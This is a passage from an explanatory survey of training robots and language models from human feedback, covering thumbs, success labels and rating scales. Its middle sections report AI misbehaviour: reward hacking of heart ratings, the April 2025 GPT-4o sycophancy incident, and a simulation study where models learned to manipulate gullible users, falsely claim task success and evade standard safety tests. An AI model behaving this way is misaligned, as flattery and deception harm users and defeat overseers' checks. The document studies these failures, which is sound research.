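| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up by 50% |
| Boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Doubled |
| Double espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |

The failure rate also fell by about half on the espresso and varied laundry tasks. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the team measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

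Amin and colleagues report training without takeovers only for the T-shirt task, so it is unclear how much of the gain on the other three tasks came from the labels and how much from the takeovers. On the T-shirt task, the success rate was already close to its maximum after the demonstrations, so most of the improvement was in speed, which the −1 per step rewards but the person's label does not.

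In a further experiment, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the policy often got it wrong before practice. After two rounds of practice, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text says the experiment used no intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for it. Until that discrepancy is explained, the result is weak evidence that success-or-failure labels alone are enough.

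The algorithm also made a large difference. Amin and colleagues trained policies on the same T-shirt data with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which copies good actions more strongly than bad ones. Both methods produced little, if any, improvement over the policy the robot had before practice.

### RL Token

RECAP retrains the entire VLA, which suits large batches of data. Xu and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, wanted a robot to improve within hours. They also use a simpler reward, which is 1 at the final step of an attempt the supervisor marks a success, and 0 otherwise.

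They first fine-tune the VLA on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations. They also train a small network to compress the VLA's internal representation of the scene into a single vector, the RL token, from which another network must be able to reconstruct the original. Then they freeze all of this and train two small networks during practice. One, the critic, estimates Q, the return to expect from a sequence of commands. The other, the actor, receives the RL token, the robot's own position and the VLA's suggested commands, and outputs an improved version. Its training minimises

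$$-Q(x, a) + \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2$$

where x is the state, a is the actor's sequence of commands, ã is the VLA's suggestion, and β sets the penalty for departing from it. The actor therefore searches close to behaviour that already works fairly well. To stop it from simply copying, training hides the suggestion half of the time.

Two further choices shorten the chain between a command and the label. The small networks handle only the critical phase of each task, such as pushing in a plug, which lasts 5 to 20 seconds. They also choose ten commands at a time, so a phase of 1,000 commands becomes 100 decisions. The critic learns by comparing its estimate for one decision with its estimate for the next, and news of a success has to travel back through the whole chain in this way. When Xu and colleagues had the actor choose single commands, it could not reliably match even the unpractised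 VLA. (That version also had to do without the RL token, because the VLA could not run 50 times a second.)

The four tasks were driving a small screw with an electric screwdriver, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Each took 400 to 1,000 attempts, or about 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot movement, not counting resets. The success rate on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%, and the critical phases became up to three times faster. In half of its attempts with the Ethernet cable, the robot was faster than every human demonstration. It had learned to press and wiggle the connector, which no demonstrator had done. Here too, the formula favors speed, because it discounts later rewards and so makes a quick success worth more than a slow one.

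The label was the only reward, but the supervisor also chose when to switch from the VLA to the small actor and could take over the controls. During a takeover, the supervisor's commands replaced the VLA's suggestion in the stored data, so the penalty pulled the actor towards those commands.

To test the effect of takeovers alone, Xu and colleagues trained the VLA to imitate the demonstrations and the same takeovers, without using the reward. On the Ethernet task, this policy succeeded about as often as the one trained with RL Token but was slower. This is consistent with the view that a policy trained by imitation cannot work faster than the people it imitates. However, the VLA was already reliable at the Ethernet task before practice, so the comparison does not show whether takeovers alone could have produced the gain on the screw task.

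Xu and colleagues also tested Xiao and colleagues' method on the Ethernet cable, and it failed to learn. Xiao and colleagues had reported a 100% success rate with real robots on tasks that included inserting pegs. The robots and tasks differed, and Xu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, so the result mostly shows how sensitive learning from sparse rewards is to the set-up.

### Programs that replace the labeller

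Both methods need a person to judge every practice attempt. A success detector could do this instead. It is usually a vision-language model that uses the instruction and images of the attempt to estimate whether the robot succeeded.

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a detector with 27 billion parameters on 52,598 recorded attempts. The detector takes ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from each other camera, and outputs a probability of success in about a quarter of a second. Chen measured balanced accuracy, which averages the detector's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50%. The detector scored 95.2% on 268 attempts by a type of robot arm included in its training data, and 78.2% on 459 attempts from labs and set-ups that were not included. The same model scored slightly higher on the second set, 79.4%, before its robot training. GPT-6 Astra,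 a general model from OpenAI, scored 93.3% and 77.8% on the two sets with only four frames per attempt.

When a robot usually fails, a detector with a score of 78% can approve more failures than successes. Suppose the robot succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts and the detector is equally accurate on successes and failures. It will approve about 16 of the 20 successes and about 17 of the 80 failures. With a score of 95.2%, about one in six approved attempts will be a failure. In RECAP's reward function, each false success removes the penalty for failing. The failed attempt in the first table would start with a return of −4 instead of −104, and the value function would learn that its scenes lead to success. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures? (2026)* describes the same problem in imitation learning, where a false success enters the data as a positive example and the policy gets no signal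 that the attempt failed.

In the unfamiliar labs, RoboJev's probabilities were often lower than the actual success rate, so a threshold that works in one lab may reject good attempts in another. A person who labelled 200 videos shared by robot owners found 65 of them unclear, and Chen excluded these when calculating the detector's 93.3% accuracy. The detector can also miss a brief spill or slip that happens between the sampled frames. Chen has not yet used it to train a robot, and warns that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes (reward hacking).

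Other detectors have similar weaknesses. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%. The detectors did well when the video showed which object had moved and poorly when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. None exceeded 60% on precise assembly, the kind of work RL Token was designed for. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one strong model and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear, the opposite of RoboJev's tendency in new labs. Cropping the video to the part that mattered raised the best detector's score by 2.3 points.

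*RoboReward (2026)* found that more accurate reward models led to better policies, both in simulation and on real robots, and that even small errors in the reward could affect learning. Its own 8-billion-parameter model came first among 22 on the benchmark published with it, but scored only 62% on FailBench. Special training may not be necessary. *TOPReward (2026)* derives a score from the probabilities that an ordinary vision-language model assigns to possible answers. On 279 attempts, it ranked a random success above a random failure 96.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for a detector trained for the purpose. Using its scores to weight the examples that a robot copied raised the result on one task from 2 to 3 out of 10, but the trial was too small to establish a benefit.

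A success detector still gives only one label per attempt. Progress detectors instead estimate at each moment how much of the task is complete, and the change in that estimate can serve as a reward. Many are trained on smooth demonstrations that contain few real mistakes. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, therefore collected 3,156 attempts at handling parcels and storing medicine bottles, and marked the frames in which something went wrong. They trained their detector to predict a progress value that rises as the robot works through the stages of a task and falls during a mistake.

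Their detector, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier frames and, like RECAP's value function, spreads its prediction over 201 bins. It then chooses the likely value closest to its previous estimate instead of the average. If a scene could come from either 20% or 80% of the way through a task, the average of 50% would be wrong in both cases. On the bottle task, where about a fifth of the test attempts contained mistakes, REMORA's average error was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 when taking the median of the same predictions and 3.5 for an earlier detector called SARM. However, SARM was better at putting moments in the right order. Wang and colleagues have tested REMORA on only these two tasks and one type of robot, and have not trained a policy with it. Every attempt in their data ends in success, so REMORA has not been trained or tested on mistakes from which the robot did not recover.

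## Thumbs up and thumbs down for language models

Chatbot users rate answers for free by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon, whereas someone has to watch a robot's attempt before marking it a success or a failure. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) cannot use these clicks directly, because it needs two answers to the same prompt and a user usually sees only one. Developers who want to train on clicks therefore need a method that works with single answers, and they also have to decide how far to trust what users like.

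### KTO

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed such a method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. It also holds that each further dollar of gain matters less than the one before, and that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with gambles, the median person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

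To apply this to text, KTO needs something to take the place of the dollars. It uses the implied reward, which compares the policy with a frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference model:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt and y the answer. If training has doubled an answer's probability, r is log 2, or about 0.69. The name comes from a result that DPO also uses. A policy that best balances earning reward against staying close to the reference model multiplies each answer's probability under that model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. The logarithm of that factor is the reward, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt, so KTO needs no separate reward model.

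The reference point, z₀, is the average implied reward of the answers that the policy currently gives to the prompt. (This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has drifted from another.) KTO then computes a value for each answer:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r(x,y) - z_0)) & \text{if the label is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r(x,y))) & \text{if the label is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

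The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. It replaces Kahneman and Tversky's original curve, which made training numerically unstable. β controls how soon the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U weight good and bad answers, respectively. The loss is the average of λ − v over the data, where λ is the weight for the answer's label. Adding λ to −v only keeps the loss from going negative.

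Training treats z₀ as a fixed number, so the update for one answer is the gradient of log π(y | x) multiplied by

$$\pm\,\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(1-\sigma)$$

with a plus for a good answer and a minus for a bad one. This has the same form as REINFORCE. The label determines the direction, and the distance between r and z₀ affects only the size. The table follows a good answer to one prompt and a bad answer to another, with invented rewards, β = 0.5 and both weights at 1.

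| Moment | Answer | r | σ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, z₀ = 0 | Good | 0 | 0.50 | +0.125 |
| Start, z₀ = 0 | Bad | 0 | 0.50 | −0.125 |
| Later, z₀ = 1 | Good | 3 | 0.73 | +0.098 |
| Later, z₀ = 1 | Bad | −5 | 0.95 | −0.023 |

The good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely, and both updates shrink as the policy learns. They also shrink when r strongly conflicts with the label, so a "good" answer with an r of −9 would get a multiplier of only +0.003. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this protects against wrong labels, but it also means KTO can ignore answers that are hard to learn but necessary.

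If the policy drifts from the reference model on everything it writes, z₀ rises along with r, and the good answers gain no value. Sampling new answers to measure z₀ would be slow, so KTO uses a faster but biased estimate. It pairs each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt and averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, counting a negative average as zero. Removing z₀ lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 49.5%.

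The two weights, λ_D for good answers and λ_U for bad ones, compensate for unequal numbers of each. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight of the good answers be 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With 900 thumbs-up, 100 thumbs-down and λ_D = 1, λ_U should be between 6 and 9. This slightly favours gains, the reverse of loss aversion, but they suggest favouring losses where avoiding harm matters most, as with toxic text. They also acknowledge that people almost certainly judge text differently from gambles. The psychology is therefore best seen as the source of the idea, and the evidence for KTO has to come from experiments.

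### How KTO compares with training on pairs

In most of their 2024 experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with KTO and DPO on the same preference data, splitting each pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. GPT-4 judged the results. KTO alone beat DPO alone on Llama models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, but they found no significant difference on the smaller Pythia models. In a separate test, replacing DPO with KTO raised another model's GSM8K score from 40% to 53.5%.

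Splitting pairs is an easy test because every good answer still has a bad counterpart in the data, so Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The model won 63% of its comparisons, against 60% for DPO with full pairs, a difference within the margin of error. For Llama-7B, they discarded 90% of the good answers and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, and the resulting model still did better than DPO. They still expect DPO to work better on preference pairs that contain few errors and contradictions.

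Later work found that KTO tolerates lopsided data only up to a point. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) reports a test on Pythia-6.9B with 99% of the good answers removed. KTO's win rate was only 22.56%, and the model produced strings of repeated, meaningless tokens. Making β ten or a hundred times larger did not fix this. With 99% of the bad answers removed instead, the win rate was 48.33%. A shortage of good examples is therefore much more damaging than a shortage of bad ones, which is reassuring for products whose users mostly click thumbs-up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends KTO for thumbs data from products, including data that is 90% good and 10% bad.

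Another criticism, made in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025), is that KTO's guarantees depend on prospect theory correctly describing the people who give the labels. If it doesn't, more data may not bring the policy closer to what those people want. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*. They treat the reference model's answers as a mixture in which a share α is good. If half are good, a model that gave only the good ones could make each at most twice as likely as before. Their method stops raising a good answer's probability once it reaches this limit, which is 1/α times the original probability. It assumes the same α for every prompt, although some questions are much harder to answer well than others.

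Takahashi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their policy approaches the answers that labellers approve of. The guarantee covers only approval, so the policy will move toward flattery if labellers approve of it.

### What a click records

Users' clicks are cheaper and faster to collect than preference pairs, so developers can gather more of them. They also come from the people the product serves. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not share everyday users' priorities. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) similarly argues for learning from whole conversations, ideally in a loop where a deployed model keeps training on its users' reactions.

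Han and colleagues, who worked at Meta, trained a model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji. Hearts had some connection with lasting satisfaction. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and users who were already keen may click more hearts.

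Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the AI, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. Such data therefore contains little about what people want from, say, a tax calculation. Han and colleagues also labelled every message without a heart as 0, which counted against an answer even if the reader was satisfied. Appropriate refusals were penalized too, because users seldom react warmly to them. Filtering the data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate reward for safety.

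They combined the predicted hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety and tested the resulting chatbots on real users. With weights of 0.1 on hearts, 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7%. With a weight of 0.3 on hearts, it rose by 28%, but the helpfulness score fell further. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. When training pushed too hard for hearts, the model began to end its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This was a form of reward hacking that exploited users' habit of sending a heart as a goodbye.

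A click also records how the answer seemed when the user read it. Someone who asks a chatbot for 17 × 24 probably doesn't know the product, so a neat, confidently worded answer of 398 may well get a thumbs-up even though it is wrong. By the time the mistake causes trouble, the user has little reason to go back and change the rating.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had too much influence on ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday, 27 April, and changed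 the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs signal probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

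An example with invented scores shows how giving thumbs feedback more weight can favor flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.62. With equal weights, the flattering one does, 0.70 to 0.65. OpenAI did not publish its weights or a separate test of the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

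OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. However, the trial, like the training, relied partly on thumbs, so an answer that won approval by flattery would do well in both. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

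Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when the metrics were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier that week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It still called thumbs feedback often useful and did not renounce it as a training signal.

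### Training on users who can be manipulated

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported far worse behaviour in simulation five months before the GPT-4o update. The researchers used KTO to repeatedly train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on its own latest conversations. Other language models played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

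| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking assistant | No mention of a failed booking | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

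The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and early trials with a different training method gave similar results. The problem is therefore mainly the feedback, since any method that succeeds in raising approval will lead models to such tricks if they work.

Williams and colleagues made only some users in a therapy-style chat manipulable, since it is unrealistic to assume that everyone rewards harmful advice. Background notes hinted at which users were gullible and which were independent. Even when only 2% were manipulable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a test with equal numbers of both types, the researchers made users who liked red the manipulable ones, and the model learned to target them even though the notes did not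 mention gullibility.

To prevent this, Williams and colleagues first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but the harm barely decreased, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked best everywhere. In therapy-style chats, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

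Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after the harmful training. They showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users. Adding safety data improved the test scores but did not make the therapy-style chats much safer. A developer could look for the problem in the training conversations, but a language model acting as judge often missed the subtler manipulation there.

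No real people took part in these experiments, and some settings were artificial. For instance, the booking tool always failed. The experiments show that a model can learn to manipulate users for approval, but not how often this would happen in a real product. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which real annotators, judging factual answers and code, gave undeserved approval to models that misled them. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than annotators, because users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, while a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

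## Rating a robot on a scale, and how that compares with yes or no

With yes-or-no feedback, a robot arm that stops a centimetre short of its target gets the same "no" as one that swings the other way. A score from 0 to 10 can distinguish the two. This should help most early in training, when every attempt fails and yes-or-no labels are all the same. But people score inconsistently. Two people may give the same attempt a 6 and an 8, and one person may give it an 8 and then a 6 ten minutes later. Methods that learn from ratings differ mainly in how they handle this inconsistency.

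### A value at every step

In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), trainers rated an agent by hovering a mouse over a window. The pointer's position gave a value between −1 and 1, so the agent received feedback on every decision without the trainer pressing anything. TAMER spreads a late key press over several earlier actions, whereas GUIDE assumes a fixed delay of 2 seconds in a bowling game and 1 second in two maze games, and applies each value to the action taken that long before. The researchers chose these delays by trying out the interface themselves. If a trainer reacts more slowly than they did, GUIDE will keep applying the ratings to the wrong actions. Consistent with this, people with quicker reflexes trained better agents in hide-and-seek, one of the maze games.

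GUIDE adds the trainer's value to the game's own reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{game}}$$

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the sum over time. In the maze games, the agent lost 1 point at each step and the trainer could add at most 1, so going round in circles to collect praise could never earn more than 0. Reaching the goal earned 10.

While the trainer rates the robot, a second network learns to predict the ratings from the state and the action. After ten minutes the trainer stops, and the network supplies the human part of the reward for the next ten minutes.

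Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 people who knew nothing about the games or the algorithm. In the maze games, their agents did far better than the same algorithm without human feedback, and beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points in success rate. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well. The updated Deep TAMER received button presses and ignored the game's rewards, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the finer scale.

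### Turning drifting values into comparisons

A network that copies the trainer's values works well only if the trainer keeps giving the same behaviour the same value. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined the ratings from the GUIDE study and found that trainers often did not. The same person could give very different values to nearly identical stretches of play at least 100 steps apart. The problem was less obvious in bowling than in the mazes. Ji and Chen suggest that trainers reward any sensible attempt at first and later expect results, similar to the moving standard that led to COACH. Lapses of attention would also produce inconsistent values, and the plots do not separate the two causes.

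Their remedy is to compare ratings only with others given within the same few seconds, because the trainer's standard has little time to change in that period. For example, a trainer might give 0.6 for entering an unexplored corridor and 0.2 for hesitating, then later give 0.1 and −0.3 for the same two actions. Entering the corridor is rated higher both times, so the comparisons agree, even though a network that predicts raw values would have to fit both 0.6 and 0.1 for the same action.

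Pref-GUIDE takes windows of ten consecutive ratings, which cover 5 seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs in each. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the range, or 0.1 on this scale, the pair counts as a tie. Otherwise, the behavior with the higher rating counts as preferred. A reward model then learns from the pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula and guides the agent after the trainer has left.

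This discards the size of each gap, but a scale can still separate more pairs than two buttons can. Ten ratings of "good" or "bad" separate at most 25 of the 45 pairs, when there are five of each, and leave the other 20 tied. Ji and Chen did not test whether the additional pairs improve learning.

They reported results for all 50 trainers and for the 15 who scored highest on tests of abilities such as mental rotation and reaction speed. With the top 15, pairs from a single trainer produced better agents than GUIDE's raw values in all three games. With all 50, the pairs did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure, a maze search. Comparing neighbouring ratings removes slow drift, but it cannot correct ratings that are careless from one second to the next.

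A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, trains a separate reward model for each person and has all the models vote on every pair. The share of votes becomes the label, so a close vote counts as weak evidence. This version did best with both groups of trainers. In the two maze games it beat a reward that experts had designed from distances and the area explored. But each of the 50 people had rated each maze game for ten minutes, so the learned reward for each game used more than eight hours of human feedback. The result supports combining many people's judgements, and a developer with one trainer should not expect the same gain.

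### Sorting clips into classes

Rating every step demands constant attention. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead asked people to watch short video clips and put each one in a class, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". A reward model assigns a reward to every step of a clip and adds these up to get the clip's return. The method rescales the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and gives each class i a band of returns, from Bᵢ to Bᵢ₊₁. If R̃ is a clip's rescaled return, the predicted probability that the person will put it in class i is

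$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R - B_j)(\tilde R - B_{j+1})}}$$

The exponent is positive only if the return lies inside the band, so that class gets the highest probability. The constant k reflects how consistently the person rates. With five equal bands and k = 30, a clip with a return of 0.5 has a 62% chance of a middle rating and a 19% chance of each neighbouring one. The loss adds up the surprise at each recorded rating:

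$$L = -\sum_{\text{clips}} \log Q(c)$$

where c is the class that the person chose. Training changes the rewards so that the recorded ratings become more probable.

The method sets the width of each band to match how often the rater gives that rating. If a rater calls 80 of 100 clips "good", the "good" band widens to hold the 80 clips with the highest predicted returns. This corrects for a rater who is lenient throughout, but not for one who becomes lenient halfway through.

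Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that this loss pulls every clip towards the middle of its band, although two "good" clips may differ in quality. Their method, R4, requires only that the classes come out in the right order. At each training step it draws one clip from each of the n classes, ranks the clips from 0 to n − 1 by predicted return, and compares each rank R̂ with the person's rating c:

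$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(\hat R_i - c_i\right)^2$$

Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, and it falls to zero when the ranks match the ratings. Ordinary ranks give no gradient because they jump from one whole number to the next, so R4 uses approximate ranks that change smoothly with the returns.

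Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors, the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that place every clip above all clips from lower classes. For noisy ratings, they show that the expected loss on one clip is

$$(\hat R - \mu)^2 + \text{Var}(c)$$

where μ is the average rating that the clip would receive. The reward model cannot affect the second term, so training moves the rank towards μ. Random slips therefore do little harm so long as better clips get higher ratings on average. Drift can break this condition. If a trainer's standards rise while the agent improves, a good clip late in training may get no higher rating than a poor one at the start.

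Their study with eight people largely avoided this problem, because the participants rated a fixed collection of clips and the instructions described typical behaviours from worst to best. Seven people rated a simulated arm reaching for a target, and six rated a one-legged hopping robot. The researchers used 100 ratings per person for each task. Each participant chose how many classes to use, and the choices ranged from 4 to 12. On the reaching task, agents trained with R4 ended with an average return of −27.7, compared with −44.6 for those trained with White and colleagues' loss. On the hopping task, the averages were 1,410 and 724 respectively. Both differences were statistically significant.

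Both methods learned from the same ratings, so these results favour R4 over the older loss but do not show whether a scale is better than yes or no. Most participants worked in computing or AI. Some participants put only one clip in a class, and R4 then uses that clip at every training step, so one mistaken rating could have a large effect.

White and colleagues' study comes closer to comparing a scale with yes or no. One of the researchers rated clips of a simulated running robot using two to eight rating classes, and the agents learned better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. However, the test had one expert rater and three training runs for each number of classes.

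### Two buttons against eleven numbers

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, ran a larger test with 90 online workers. The workers watched 100 three-second clips of a humanoid robot trying to press a button. Half rated the robot by clicking "good" or "bad", and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. They then saw the same 100 clips again without being told they were repeats. Three robotics researchers who tried the task beforehand did not notice the repetition.

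| Feedback | What counted as agreement | Average agreement with own first rating |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same answer | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10 | Within one point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10 | Within two points | 77.7% |

The binary group was significantly more consistent when the scale ratings had to match exactly or within one point. The difference disappeared when ratings could be up to two points apart, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the scale is about as consistent as binary feedback if small mismatches do not matter.

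But widening the tolerance makes the test easier only for the scale. With a tolerance of two points, a first rating of 5 matches anything from 3 to 7, which is five of the eleven possible answers. Someone choosing at random from the whole scale would match an earlier rating exactly 9% of the time, but would come within two points of it 40% of the time. People rarely use the whole scale, and someone choosing at random from 5 to 9 would come within two points 76% of the time. Random clicks on "good" and "bad", chosen equally often, would agree only 50% of the time. The tolerance also counts a 6 followed by a 4 as agreement, even though the verdict has changed.

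Exact matching, on the other hand, is too strict, because it counts a change from 7 to 8 as a full disagreement, just like a much more important change from "good" to "bad". The figures therefore show that most second ratings fell near the first, but they cannot establish that the two forms are equally reliable.

Yu and colleagues also compared each person's first 100 ratings as a whole with the second 100. The two sets differed significantly for 27 of the 45 people who used the scale and 15 of the 45 who used buttons. The higher count for the scale may be partly because a finer scale makes small changes easier to detect. Across both groups, 48 people became noticeably more generous and 26 stricter. The clips were identical in both sets, so ratings can drift even when the robot's behavior stays the same, and rising expectations of an improving robot cannot explain these changes.

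To see whether consistency might affect learning, the researchers also measured how well the feedback matched the quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate from it: a rescaled Q-value for TAMER, the ranking of the available actions for policy shaping, and the advantage for COACH. They found no significant difference between the two groups on any of them. The scale's ratings were noisier and more detailed than the buttons', but not measurably more or less accurate. The whole study took an average of 29 minutes 56 seconds with the scale and 29 minutes 22 seconds with the buttons.

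### STEADY

A program can't tell whether a 6 means approval without knowing how the trainer uses the scale. Yu and colleagues wrote a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) to work this out from the ratings. It sorts a trainer's ratings into a positive and a negative group. For the first 20 ratings, anything above the average is positive. STEADY then puts each later rating in whichever group leaves the two furthest apart by Wasserstein distance, the average distance that values would have to move to turn one group into the other.

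Suppose the positive group contains 8 and 9, the negative group contains 4 and 5, and the trainer gives a 6. Adding it to the positive group would leave the groups about 3.2 points apart, while adding it to the negative group would leave them 3.5 apart. STEADY therefore treats the 6 as disapproval, even though 6 is above the middle of the scale.

The filter also gives each rating a weight. A rating farther from the other group than its own group's average gets a weight above 1, and a rating between the two averages generally gets a weight below 1. If a new rating could plausibly belong to either group, STEADY moves the lowest positive rating into the negative group and the highest negative rating into the positive group. The learning algorithm receives the weight with a plus or minus sign, so any method built for "good" and "bad" feedback can use it.

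To test the filter, the researchers trained TAMER agents on each participant's feedback and ran every agent ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. The table shows how much higher the average return was with STEADY than with each alternative.

| Alternative | STEADY's lead in average return |
|---|---|
| Good or bad buttons | 4.22 |
| Scale ratings minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Scale ratings split into good and bad at 5 | 4.99 |
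| Scale ratings split at the average of recent ratings | 6.07 |

All four differences were significant. They also imply that, without STEADY, the scale did no better than the buttons, since agents trained on ratings minus 5 averaged 0.9 points less than those trained on button presses. The gain from finer feedback therefore depended on how the program interpreted it.

However, Yu and colleagues developed and tested the filter on ratings from the same study, so its advantage may be smaller with new raters. The participants also rated recordings of a partly trained robot and never saw the effects of their own feedback. A live trainer may change standards as the agent improves, and because STEADY keeps old ratings in its groups, it could then mix ratings given under different standards.

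### Stars, pairs and reference points

Pairwise choices are another alternative to a scale, and they give the rater a reference point every time. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022) had 30 people teach Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The robot started from a demonstration in which the ball missed the cup. One group gave each movement one to five stars, and the other watched two movements and chose the better one.

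The two groups used different learning algorithms. With star ratings, the robot tried ten variations of its current movement, then shifted towards an average that gave more weight to the better-rated ones. With choices, it tried two variations in opposite directions and adopted the preferred one as its new starting point. Hindemith and colleagues set both algorithms to narrow their search at the same rate per movement.

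The robot learned faster from pairwise choices, although participants found the two interfaces about equally good to use. In a follow-up, the researchers replaced people's judgements with a camera that measured the distance between ball and cup. They concluded that the gap came from the human feedback, not from one algorithm being better. The participants had never seen a successful movement, so those giving stars had to decide what three stars meant before they knew how good the robot could become. If they gave every early miss one star, the ratings would not show which miss was closest.

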